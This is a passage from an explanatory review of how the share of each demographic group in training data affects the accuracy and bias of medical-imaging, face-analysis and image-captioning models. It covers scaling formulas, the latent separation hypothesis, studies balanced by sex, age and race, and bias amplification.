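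Suppose a second group has the same values except for a δ of 0.10. With 5,000 images each, the groups have risks of 0.074 and 0.124, and the gap of 0.05 equals the difference between their δ values. The developer could close the gap only by cutting the better-served group to about 276 images. Both risks would then be about 0.120, a decrease of about 0.004 for the worse-served group and an increase of about 0.046 for the other.

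The formula also implies that, if the groups have the same σ and p, average risk across a population is lowest when each group's share of the training images is proportional to γ^(1/(p+1)), where γ is its share of the population. With p at 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the training images. Its share is larger because the model has seen fewer images of it, so each extra image helps more. In the example, moving from 10% to 19% lowers the small group's risk from 0.092 to 0.083 and raises the large group's only from 0.0705 to 0.0711. Even a developer who cares only about average performance therefore has a reason to over-represent small groups.

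### Changing the data and changing the weights

Rolf and colleagues tested the formula on five datasets, two of which contain images. The first image dataset has small pictures of birds, horses, cars and planes. A model had to decide whether each subject moves by air or by land, and the two groups were animals and vehicles. The second is a public archive of skin-lesion photographs, which they split into patients under 55 and those 55 or over. The other three datasets contain book reviews, online-course records and census records. For each dataset, they kept the size of the training set fixed and varied one group's share of it from 0% to 100%.

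Average error changed little across the middle of the range, though each group's error could change considerably. The average rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the pictures, and when older patients made up less than 20% of the skin photographs. A developer can therefore often reduce one group's error without raising the average much.

The fitted curves varied a lot between groups. For animals, p was 0.47 and the other two terms were close to zero, so quadrupling the number of animal pictures would roughly halve the error, while adding vehicle pictures would barely change it. For older skin patients, p was only 0.20, so quadrupling the number of images would cut the loss by about a quarter. These values are rough, because quite different parameter combinations fit the same results.

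This uncertainty matters if a developer uses the formula to plan a dataset. Rolf and colleagues used it with a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to choose the mix of two genres that should minimise the loss of the worse-served genre. On average, their mix beat both equal shares and population shares. But across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a new dataset of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

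A developer who can't collect new images can give more weight to the existing images of an underrepresented group. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each example by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the training set. If a group is 10% of the population and 1% of the training set, each of its images counts ten times. The model then depends heavily on a few images, including whatever is unusual about them. Group distributionally robust optimisation instead trains the model to lower the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

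On the image datasets, both methods helped most when one group was almost absent, and the second reduced the groups' losses more than importance weighting did. Both helped less than a well-chosen allocation, and their benefit shrank when the allocation was already good. On the other datasets, importance weighting had little effect on two models and made the book-review model worse. Reweighting only partly replaces collecting different data, because it gives a group's existing images more weight without adding new ones.

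Adding data can also make a model worse, which the formula does not allow for. One study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images in the full skin archive, all of benign lesions. Rolf and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. When they left SONIC out of training, the AUC on patients from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

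### Groups whose allocation makes little difference

The formula takes many trained models to fit, and it describes how a group's error rate responds to more data but not why. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for something a developer could measure beforehand. They first trained models on a random sample of a dataset (pre-training). They then trained the models further (fine-tuning) on eleven sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

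They did this with four datasets, which contained handwritten digits, chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR), skin lesions (HAM10000) and online comments. For each attribute, they divided the examples into two groups, fine-tuned nine models at every allocation and fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share of the fine-tuning set. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy on a group is about 14 percentage points higher when the whole fine-tuning set comes from that group than when none of it does.

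The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. These are some of the averages for the two groups in each pair when Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model:

| Attribute | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 0.004 | 0.058 |
| Age | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| Race (white or non-white) | −0.003 | not tested |
| X-ray view (frontal or lateral) | 0.034 | not tested |
| Source of the image | not tested | 0.129 |
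| Random split | 0.000 | −0.010 |

The random split is a useful check because its true slope should be zero. Compared with it, the gender and race slopes for X-rays are close to zero, while the sex slope for skin lesions is clearly real. The same attribute can therefore matter for one task and dataset and hardly at all for another.

Alloula and colleagues then tested three common explanations for which groups benefit from extra data: the group was rare in the pre-training data, the pre-trained model performed badly on it, or one answer was much more common than the other within it. None worked across all the datasets. X-rays showing support devices, such as tubes or pacemakers, made up only about a fifth of the pre-training data, yet adding more of them in fine-tuning did not reduce the model's loss on them. For online comments, the groups on which the model started out worst gained the most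 from extra data, with a correlation of 0.93, and the balance of answers predicted the gains about as well. For skin lesions, none of the three explanations predicted the gains.

### The latent separation hypothesis

Their own explanation concerns how a network represents images internally. Before its last layer classifies an image, the network turns the image into a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in the X-ray model. This list is called the image's latent representation and can be pictured as a point in space. The last layer divides that space into two sides, "disease" and "no disease".

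The latent separation hypothesis is that the further apart two groups lie in a model's latent space, the more their shares of the training data matter. If X-rays of women and men with the same diagnosis lie in the same part of that space, a boundary learned from men will also work for women. Otherwise, the model needs examples of both to learn a boundary that suits both.

Alloula and colleagues used handwritten digits to illustrate that a group's share of the data matters more when the groups are further apart in the pre-trained model's internal representation. The model had to sort red and green digits into odd and even, a task for which colour is irrelevant. Red and green digits were close together in the representation, while digits below 5 were about twice as far from the higher digits. As expected, the model did almost as well on a colour that was missing from fine-tuning, but its accuracy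 on low or high digits dropped sharply as that group's share of the fine-tuning data fell. Both pairs of groups had equal sizes, the same balance of odd and even, and equal starting accuracy, so none of these three common explanations could account for the difference.

To measure separation, they used the total variation distance, or TV. If μ(S) and ν(S) are the shares of each group's points that fall in a region S, then

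TV = the largest value of |μ(S) − ν(S)| over all regions S.

Separation is 0 when the groups are distributed identically and 1 when they do not overlap. The comparison covers only images with the same correct answer, so differences in disease prevalence between the groups do not count as separation.

They also proved a limit on how much allocation can matter. Suppose TV is at most ε for each correct answer, and compare two models that share the same latent representations but whose last layers learned from different allocations. Then

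change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy,

where both changes ignore the sign. The reasoning is short. A model's accuracy on a group depends on how many of the group's points fall on the correct side of the boundary. When the groups' points are distributed almost alike, that accuracy must be within ε of the model's overall accuracy. Each of the two models can differ by ε, which gives 2ε. With ε at 0.03 and an overall change of 0.002, no choice of allocation could change the group's accuracy by more than 6.2 percentage points.

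The proof assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the test population does not change, and that representations stay fixed during fine-tuning. It shows that low separation guarantees low sensitivity, but sensitivity may be high or low when separation is high.

Estimating TV is also difficult. Alloula and colleagues compared the groups on each number in the list separately and averaged the results. This average can be lower than the TV in the proof, because two groups can look alike on every number and still differ in how the numbers combine. Small samples, however, raise the estimate. In the skin-lesion data, even randomly chosen groups had an estimated TV above 0.25, which would allow accuracy to change by more than 50 percentage points.

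The evidence for the hypothesis is therefore mainly experimental. In all three real datasets, groups that lay further apart were more sensitive to allocation. Alloula and colleagues also found this correlation when they fine-tuned whole networks or trained them from scratch, with coefficients from 0.33 to 0.93. The skin-lesion result adds little evidence because it involves only four attributes and a random split.

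A correlation does not show that separation causes the sensitivity, so Alloula and colleagues also tried to reduce the separation directly. During pre-training on X-rays, they added a penalty that pulled the average representations of frontal and lateral views together. Across five attributes, mean TV fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the average effect of allocation on accuracy fell from 0.010 to zero. They call this evidence preliminary, which seems right. The original effect was only one percentage point, and the penalty also reduced overall accuracy from 79.4% to 73.7%, so it may have removed other useful information. The proof also places no limit on the change in accuracy at a TV of 0.87, so it cannot explain the result.

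The most practical test used two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each pre-trained on more than a million images. In both models, X-rays differed most by view and scanner type, then by age, ethnicity and gender. Alloula and colleagues correctly predicted that balancing the fine-tuning data would matter most for view and scanner type. Balancing by either one raised the groups' mean accuracy by about two to three points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. Across all attributes tested, the correlation between the separation of groups within a model and the sensitivity of its accuracy to their balance was between 0.60 and 0.95.

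A hospital with a limited budget could use such a measurement to decide which images to collect first. But a model can have low sensitivity to a group's share of the data and still perform badly on that group at every allocation. Alloula and colleagues also warn that developers could misuse their findings to justify not collecting data about marginalised people. Their groups were broad, so a flat slope for white and non-white patients does not rule out a steep one for a particular ethnic group. They did not test any intersectional groups.

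### What pre-trained networks encode about intersectional groups

Krug and Stober examined intersectional groups but did not vary any group's share of the training data. They took three networks trained to name objects in ImageNet photographs and showed them faces from FairFace's 126 combinations of race, age and gender. At various layers, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify a face's group from the network's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains information about the groups.

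In the middle layers, the probes separated the training faces well but did much worse on new ones. The good training results are weak evidence because the probes learned from at most about 14,500 faces, each with tens of thousands of numbers in those layers, and so could succeed by fitting the peculiarities of individual pictures.

Krug and Stober also averaged the internal numbers for each group and compared the averages, a method less prone to this problem. Age made the largest difference in all three networks, especially for children under 3 and people over 70. Race made a smaller difference, and the networks produced similar patterns for Latino, White, Indian and Middle Eastern faces. The averages for women and men differed mainly between the ages of 10 and 59, when hairstyles, make-up and facial hair are more likely to distinguish them.

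If the latent separation hypothesis holds for faces, a developer who builds on these networks should worry more about how the training data is divided among age groups than between women and men. This is only a prediction, and it depends on the task, because Alloula and colleagues compare images with the same correct answer, whereas Krug and Stober compared all the faces in each group.

### Women and men in medical images

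Medical researchers have varied the mix of women and men in training data more directly, and their results appear to conflict. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models to detect 14 diseases in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used the same number of images every time, included equal numbers of cases of each disease for women and men, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

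Models trained only on men did worse on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. Even with a 25–75 mix, the average AUC for the smaller group was significantly lower than with a balanced training set. But models trained on a balanced set did about as well on each gender as models trained only on that gender, which fits the levelling-off in Rolf and colleagues' formula. Larrazabal and colleagues found the same pattern with two other network designs and in CheXpert, a second X-ray collection.

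In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) returned to the NIH and CheXpert collections. They used one X-ray per patient, because some patients in the NIH data had as many as 184 and a few people could strongly influence a model. They then trained models on data that was 0%, 50% or 100% women. In most cases, the models did not consistently do better on whichever gender formed the majority, as they would have if imbalance were the only cause of the gap. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, models did better on men in the NIH data at every mix, even when trained only on women. In CheXpert, they did better on women at every mix.

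The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Larrazabal and colleagues mainly asked whether a model does better on women after training on more women, while Weng and colleagues mainly asked whether it does as well on women as on men. A model can improve on women and still do worse on them than on men, as in the example where the two groups had different values of δ. Weng and colleagues conclude that the training mix influences the gap, strongly for some diseases, but does not fully explain it.

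Larrazabal and colleagues' results differ more from the gender slope of 0.004 that Alloula and colleagues measured on X-rays, most likely because of pre-training. Alloula and colleagues' models were pre-trained on about 33,000 X-rays of both women and men, so even a model with 0% women in its fine-tuning set had already been trained on many X-rays of women. Larrazabal and colleagues' models were pre-trained only on ImageNet photographs. The two teams also studied different diseases and used different X-ray collections.

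It is uncertain what else might cause the gap. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast tissue can cast a shadow over the lower lungs, which makes X-rays of women harder to read, even for radiologists. Weng and colleagues tested this explanation by cropping off the lower two-fifths of every image. Performance fell slightly for both genders, but the gap remained. They also tested pneumothorax models trained on each collection with images from the other, and large gaps appeared only with NIH test images, whichever collection the model had trained on. This suggests that the cause lies in the NIH images or their labels rather than in anatomy, which should have a similar effect in both collections.

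One possible cause is the chest drain, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A model can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that, in both collections, models did worse on pneumothorax patients without drains and on people who had a drain but no pneumothorax. If women and men in a collection have drains at different rates, their error rates could differ whatever each group's share of the training data.

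A group can also benefit more from another group's images than from its own. Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, trained two kinds of model to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, using five mixes from 0% to 100% women. A simple model based on age and three brain measurements performed equally well at every mix. A neural network that used the whole scan improved for both sexes as the share of women rose, but the improvement was clear only when it predicted which patients with mild impairment would develop Alzheimer's. Petersen and colleagues suggest that women may have greater cognitive decline than men with the same amount of brain damage, and so be diagnosed at an earlier stage of the disease. They think this might make women's scans more useful for training, but they call for more research. Rolf and colleagues'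 formula cannot represent this effect, because its τ² term treats all images alike.

### Age in skin and chest images

Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, compared sex and age in the same archive of skin images. They trained models on seven mixes of women and men and tested them on balanced sets. Their standard model did clearly better on men when men made up 95% or all of the training data. It did about equally well on both sexes when women made up 95%, and better on women only when the training data included no men. The gap between the sexes therefore depended largely on the training mix, but the effect was not the same in both directions.

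Dataset size may affect this result. Raumanns and colleagues cite a study by Sies and others of a commercial skin-cancer classifier that was trained mostly on images of men but showed no significant difference between the sexes. It was trained on more than 150,000 images, while Raumanns and colleagues used a few thousand in their own experiments. In a set that large, even a small share can amount to thousands of images.

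Changing the mix of ages in the training data did not remove the performance gap between age groups. Raumanns and colleagues built three training sets of skin lesion images: one with mostly younger patients, one with equal numbers in five age bands, and one with mostly older patients. Models trained on each set had the highest AUC for people aged 50 or under and the lowest for people over 80. This was true even of the set with mostly older patients, which had about 820 images of people over 80 and fewer than 120 of people aged 50 or under. They suspect that wrinkles and changes in pigment make lesions on older skin harder to judge. They ran only five repetitions and no significance tests, but the pattern held for all three training methods they tried.

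This result is a reason for caution about studies that compare groups without changing the training data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that X-ray models did worse on the youngest and oldest patients, who were also under-represented in the training data. Their small numbers may be the reason. But if Raumanns and colleagues had trained only on their younger-skewed set, they would also have found that the model did poorly on the oldest patients, who were under-represented, even though adding more of those patients would not have closed the gap.

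## What happens when the mix of training faces is changed

The effect of changing the mix of training faces depends partly on the task. Researchers have varied the mix for face detection (finding the faces in a picture), attribute classification (giving a face a label, such as a gender or an age group), and face recognition (deciding whether two photographs show the same person). The gaps between groups usually changed, but training on equal numbers of images from each group rarely produced equal accuracy.

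### Gender classifiers trained on FairFace

Kärkkäinen and Joo compared FairFace with three older training sets. UTKFace has about 20,000 faces, LFWA+ (a labelled version of Labeled Faces in the Wild) has about 13,000, and CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. They trained the same type of network on each dataset, and also on subsets of 9,000 and 18,000 FairFace images to see whether FairFace's size explained the results. They tested the models on faces from tweets, news photographs and pictures of protests, which came from different sources than the training images. The table gives the percentage of faces whose gender each model classified correctly, averaged over the three test sets.

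| Training set | Women | Men | White | Non-White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, full | 95.0 | 95.9 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| FairFace, 18,000 images | 93.0 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 93.4 |
| FairFace, 9,000 images | 92.1 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 92.1 |
| UTKFace | 84.3 | 93.1 | 91.0 | 88.7 |
| LFWA+ | 62.0 | 94.3 | 85.0 | 81.5 |
| CelebA | 94.7 | 82.9 | 88.4 | 85.3 |

Training on 9,000 FairFace images gave better overall accuracy than training on all of CelebA, so size does not explain FairFace's advantage. Racial balance does not fully explain it either. Kärkkäinen and Joo also list UTKFace as racially balanced, but training on it gave 90.4% overall accuracy, compared with 94.1% for a similar number of FairFace images. The datasets also differ in where the photographs came from and who labelled them, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of each group's share of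 the images.

The largest accuracy gaps are between women and men, and they follow the gender mix of the training data. LFWA+ is mostly male, and the model trained on it misclassified 38% of women. CelebA has more women than men, and the model trained on it did worse on men. Gender classification is unusually sensitive to the gender mix because gender is both the group being compared and the label being predicted. A model trained mostly on men can therefore lower its loss by favoring "male" when a face is ambiguous.

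This tendency also affected intersectional groups. The LFWA+ model was right about only 43.2% of Black women. The CelebA model was right about 91.9%, almost the same as the full FairFace model's 91.7%, although CelebA is not racially balanced. The CelebA model did worst on East Asian men, at 65.3%. Someone who had counted only the races in CelebA would probably have expected the model to do badly on Black women.

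The FairFace models also classified race, and similar numbers of training images did not lead to similar accuracy. The full model correctly classified 92.8% of White faces, 81.5% of Black faces and 37.6% of Southeast Asian faces. When the training set grew from 9,000 images to its full size, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.8% for White faces but fell from 28.1% to 24.7% for Latino faces. Unreliable race labels probably account for some of these errors.

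### The companies named in Gender Shades

After *Gender Shades*, the three companies it had named released new versions of their gender classifiers. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested these versions on the same parliamentary portraits in August 2018. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rate between the best-served and worst-served combinations of skin tone and gender had shrunk from 21 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 34 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34 to 17 for IBM. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate with all three products.

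The follow-up audit also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. Nobody had tested these products on the portraits in 2017, so the results do not show whether the products had improved.

Errors fell between the two audits although the portraits stayed the same, so the portraits' lighting and resolution cannot have made the original errors unavoidable. It is less clear whether better training data caused the drop. Microsoft said in June 2018 that it had expanded and revised its training and test datasets, begun collecting more data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself. Outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed. The companies may also have tuned their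 products to this kind of photograph. The benchmark was not public, but the *Gender Shades* paper described it in enough detail for others to rebuild it.

Better gender classification does not guarantee better face recognition. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms. When comparing two photographs, the algorithms wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for Caucasian faces, depending on the algorithm.

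### Recognition and the share of women

A face recognition system turns each photograph into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity is above a chosen threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. It can make a false match, by accepting two different people as one, or a false non-match, by rejecting two photographs of the same person. These systems have usually been less accurate for women than for men, and many researchers blamed the shortage of women in training data.

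Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, tested that explanation. They took two large collections of web photographs, VGGFace2 and MS1MV2, and made seven training sets from each. Five of the seven had the same number of people and images but ranged from all men to all women. The researchers trained the same type of network on each set with three loss functions, for a total of 42 training runs.

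The most accurate combination used MS1MV2 and a method called combined margin loss. Each of the five equal-sized sets had about 1.9 million images of 22,499 people. The table shows the results on MORPH, a collection of police mugshot-style photographs. Each figure is the percentage of same-person pairs the system accepted when the threshold let through 0.001% of different-person pairs.

| Women in training set | Caucasian men | Caucasian women | African American men | African American women |
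|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50 | 94.94 | 99.81 | 97.88 |
| 25% | 99.21 | 96.51 | 99.78 | 98.58 |
| 50% | 99.24 | 97.45 | 99.72 | 98.44 |
| 75% | 98.59 | 97.57 | 99.43 | 98.85 |
| 100% | 90.91 | 97.71 | 94.79 | 98.35 |

The training mix matters, because the system did better on women than on men when it was trained only on women. But with equal numbers of women and men, it still rejected 2.55% of same-person pairs for Caucasian women and 0.76% for Caucasian men. Most of the gain for Caucasian women came before their share reached 50%, which roughly matches the scaling formula in the previous section. For African American women, the system did best when the training set was 75% women, slightly better than at 100%.

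The gaps in the table are smallest when the training set is 75% women, but the paper's abstract says that a training set with more men than women minimises the gap. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of work by research teams at Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology, agrees with the table. The smaller differences are still uncertain because there was only one training run for each combination.

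Albiero and colleagues also compared each full training set with a version balanced by removing images of men. With a standard softmax loss, balancing improved accuracy for both sexes. In one test on African American faces, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 84.8% for women and from 91.4% to 94.6% for men, even though balancing removed more than 500,000 images of men. With combined margin loss, however, the full training set gave better accuracy for both sexes in six of eight comparisons.

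### Recognition and racial mix

Wang and Deng (2019), in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, built two training sets to study race in face recognition. The racial mix in BUPT-Globalface roughly matches that of the world's population, while BUPT-Balancedface has about 7,000 people in each of four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They assigned the labels using each celebrity's listed nationality and Face++ software. They tested on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), which covers the same four groups.

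One experiment used training sets of 12,000 people and raised the Caucasian share from 40% to 70%, with the rest split equally among the other groups. The gap in accuracy between Caucasian and African faces grew from 5.5 to 7.7 percentage points. With the much larger BUPT datasets and a softmax loss, the gap was 5.6 points after training on Globalface and 2.8 after training on Balancedface. Reducing the Caucasian share therefore narrowed the gap, but training on balanced data did not eliminate it.

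Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, asked whether balance was even the best choice. They trained models on 89 different mixes from BUPT-Balancedface, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person, and tested them on 6,000 pairs of RFW photographs from each group. They measured unevenness by the variance of the four accuracies, which is their average squared distance from the mean. These are three of the mixes:

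| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| 30% African, others equal | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| 30% Caucasian, others equal | 71.9 | 71.6 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 74.6 | 11.4 |

Gwilliam and colleagues emphasise the second row, where a few more African faces gave more even results with the same average accuracy. The third row is a reason to doubt how much of that improvement is real. The variance also fell when faces were added from the group that already did best, which should not make the results more even. Of the 22 mixes closest to balance, 21 had a lower variance than the balanced set, and the average across all 22 was about 11.4. The balanced model's variance may have been high by chance. Small changes to the mix also had large effects. Replacing about 84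 of the 5,000 people lowered the variance from 12.2 to 8.2. The paper describes no repeated training runs for these mixes, so it does not establish that 30% African faces is better than 25%.

Their experiments with a single group in the training set are better evidence, because they repeated each one five times. These are the average accuracies with ArcFace, the best of the four training methods they tried:

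| Trained only on | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5 | 75.0 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Asian | 58.6 | 71.8 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| Caucasian | 71.5 | 76.4 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Indian | 61.2 | 68.5 | 73.7 | 75.8 |

The model trained on Asian faces did worse on Asian faces than the models trained on African or Caucasian faces. The same was true for Indian faces. The models trained on African and Caucasian faces were evidently better at telling people apart in general, and this outweighed the benefit of training on the group being tested.

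The reason may be differences in the photographs, which can make equal numbers of images from each group unequally useful for training. Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces fill more of the picture in the training set than in RFW, while African and Caucasian faces have similar proportions in both. This might have happened because Wang and Deng's main source had too few Asian and Indian people, so they downloaded more from Google.

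The number of photographs per person also affects accuracy. Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people in each group and ten photographs of each person. They then added 12,500 photographs to one group, either five more of each person or ten each of 1,250 new people. In all but one comparison, adding photographs of the same people raised accuracy more than adding new people. Auditors who count only photographs, or only people, would miss this difference.

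### Face detection with one group left out

In a newer experiment on face detection, *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), Moussi, Ronval and colleagues labelled part of WIDER FACE, a standard set of photographs for training face detectors. One annotator recorded the perceived ethnicity (Asian, Black, Indian or White) and sex of each face. The researchers removed images with very small, blurred or hidden faces, and images in which any face was hard to label. About 71% of the remaining 16,256 images show White people.

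The researchers trained YOLOv5, a widely used detection model, three times for each experiment and averaged the results. They divided the area shared by the predicted box and the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered, and counted a face as found if this ratio reached a set minimum. They averaged recall over minimums from 0.5 to 0.65. They used the same test set throughout and matched image difficulty across groups.

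With all groups in the training data, the model missed Black faces most often. It detected White faces slightly less often than Asian and Indian ones, although White people were by far the largest group. The disparity, which Moussi and colleagues define as the standard deviation of the groups' recall, was 0.024.

They then left out one ethnic group at a time, keeping the number of training images equal across these experiments. This is the recall for each group:

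| Group left out | Asian | Black | Indian | White | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.920 | 0.857 | 0.915 | 0.895 | 0.025 |
| Black | 0.911 | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.900 | 0.033 |
| Indian | 0.908 | 0.865 | 0.920 | 0.894 | 0.021 |

Leaving out Asian or Indian faces did no visible harm to the omitted group, and Asian recall was highest for the model trained without Asian faces. Leaving out Black faces produced the lowest recall for Black people and the widest disparity. But their recall was only two to three percentage points lower than with the other two models, and Black people had the lowest recall in every row, so their absence from the training data explains at most part of the gap. Moussi and colleagues never left out White faces, so the experiment does not show how much the largest group depends on its own images.

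They also repeated the test by sex. With everyone included, recall was 0.760 for women and 0.730 for men, although men made up 55% of the dataset. Leaving women out of the training data narrowed the gap from 0.030 to 0.014, but only because recall for women fell to 0.745 while recall for men barely changed. Leaving out men widened the gap to 0.077, so a developer who compared only the gaps would choose the model trained without women.

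These results are tentative because three training runs are few for measuring differences of one or two percentage points, and Moussi and colleagues report only the averages. Recall is also much lower in the experiments on sex than in those on ethnicity, and they do not explain why. They warn that labels from a single annotator may contain errors. They also examined ethnicity and sex separately, so the results do not show how Black women in particular are affected.

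### Causes other than group share

If a gap remains after balanced training, something else must contribute to it. Researchers have looked for other causes by keeping the trained model fixed and changing the test photographs.

Hairstyle and the visible area of the face have the clearest effect on recognition. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes a 2021 study by Albiero and others that used a program to mark the face in each photograph. In most MORPH photographs of women, the face filled 25% to 45% of the picture, compared with 45% to 70% for men. Women's hair more often covered their ears and the sides of their faces, and their faces tended to be smaller. The researchers then masked every image outside a common area and paired each photograph of a woman with a photograph of a man showing nearly the same parts of the face.

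In these matched photographs, the false non-match rate for African American and Caucasian women was the same as for men, or slightly lower. For Asian faces, the gap between women and men narrowed but remained. The network was the same throughout and had been trained on far more men than women. The gap in false non-matches therefore came largely from the test photographs, at least for the first two groups.

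*Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, K.S. and colleagues, 2020) restricted its tests to neutral expressions, to heads that were not tilted up or down, and to photographs with no hair or hat over the forehead. The gender gap in accuracy persisted each time, but excluding photographs with covered foreheads does not control for hair over the ears and jaw.

Matching the visible area did not remove the gap in false matches. The network still gave photographs of two different women higher similarity scores than photographs of two different men. The review takes this to mean that women's faces are inherently more alike, but the scores come from a network trained mostly on men, which may have learned fewer of the details that distinguish women. In the 2020 study, balanced training did not remove the difference, which is evidence against the explanation based on training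 data but does not rule out others. The researchers also matched women and men on face proportions and found no effect on the scores.

There is evidence against skin tone as a main cause of false matches in well-lit mugshots, although darker skin is a common explanation for racial gaps in false matches. Krishnapriya and others, whose work the review describes, tested this explanation only among African American men in MORPH, so that differences between races could not confuse the result. If dark skin caused false matches, the pairs of different men with the highest similarity scores should have had darker skin than pairs with average scores, but the distribution of skin tones was nearly the same in both groups. The result may not apply to gender classification or to poorly lit photographs.

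Exposure can distort the skin-tone labels in such studies. In one example from the review, a program rated 150 photographs of the same African American person mostly as skin types I to III. After colour correction, most ratings were III to V. An auditor who grouped the uncorrected photographs by measured skin tone would have put many in the wrong group. The example does not show how much exposure contributes to recognition errors.

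To test the effect of poor image quality, Wang and Deng trained models on BUPT-Balancedface, then added increasing amounts of blur and noise to the RFW test photographs. Accuracy fell more for African faces than for Caucasian faces, so the gap widened. A model that seems fairly even across groups on clear portraits may therefore show a much larger gap on blurred images from a security camera.

Changing the training method can also change the gap, even with the same data. Wang and Deng adjusted the margin, a setting in the loss function that controls how far apart the network must place different people. They kept it fixed for Caucasian faces and let a second program choose larger margins for the other groups. On BUPT-Balancedface, the softmax version of this method reduced the gap between the best and worst groups from 3.0 points to 0.6 and raised average accuracy from 92.4% to 94.3%. The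 ArcFace version reduced the gap only from 2.5 points to 1.6. Wang and Deng changed the loss but not the network's architecture, and Gwilliam and colleagues used the same basic network for all four of their methods, so neither study separates the effect of architecture from that of group share.

The decision threshold affects which errors a group suffers. Most of the studies in the review found that, with a single threshold for everyone, African Americans had more false matches and Caucasians had more false non-matches. If the system unlocks a phone, a false match lets in a stranger and a false non-match locks out the owner. Setting a separate threshold for each group could equalise their false match rates, but their false non-match rates might still differ, and the system would have to know each person's group.

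A confidence threshold can also change the result of an audit of gender classification. IBM tested its updated product on a reconstruction of the *Gender Shades* benchmark and reported a 3.46% error rate for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers in which its classifier was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and measured 16.97%.

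## How associations in images and captions pass into models

A model can learn stereotypes even from a dataset that shows every group equally often. Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs of women and 500 of men, and 80 of the women (16%) and 20 of the men (4%) are cooking. In some pictures the pan is hidden or the kitchen is blurred, so a model trained to recognise cooking lowers its average loss by using a woman's appearance as a cue for cooking, just as it uses a stove or a spoon.

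### Bias amplification

Bias amplification is when a model shows an association more strongly than its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured it for 66 kinds of object in COCO and 212 activities in imSitu, a collection of photographs each labelled with an activity and the people and things involved. Their models predicted the person's gender along with the objects or the activity.

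For an activity o and a gender g, they defined a bias score:

b(o, g) = images of o with a person of gender g / images of o with a woman or a man.

They calculated this score from the training labels and again from the model's predictions on new images. For each activity, they took the gender with more than half of the training images and subtracted its training score from its predicted score. The mean over all activities is the amplification. These are three of their examples:

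| Activity | Majority gender | Score in training data | Score in predictions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Women | 0.66 | 0.84 | +0.18 |
| Serving | Women | 0.60 | 0.88 | +0.28 |
| Tuning | Men | 0.88 | 1.00 | +0.12 |

The mean amplification for these three is 0.19, but they are among the worst cases. Across all imSitu activities, the mean was 0.050, and fewer than half showed any amplification. For COCO's objects, the mean was 0.036, and about two-thirds showed amplification. Amplification was larger where the training data was already very uneven.

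A model can exaggerate an imbalance in its data even though training rewards it for matching the labels. One way this can happen is when the model has to guess. Suppose 66 of 100 cooks are women, and the model can tell the gender of only half of the cooks, 33 women and 17 men. Each of the other 50 is more likely to be a woman, so the model is most accurate if it answers "woman" for all of them. It then labels 83 of the 100 cooks as women.

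### The direction of amplification

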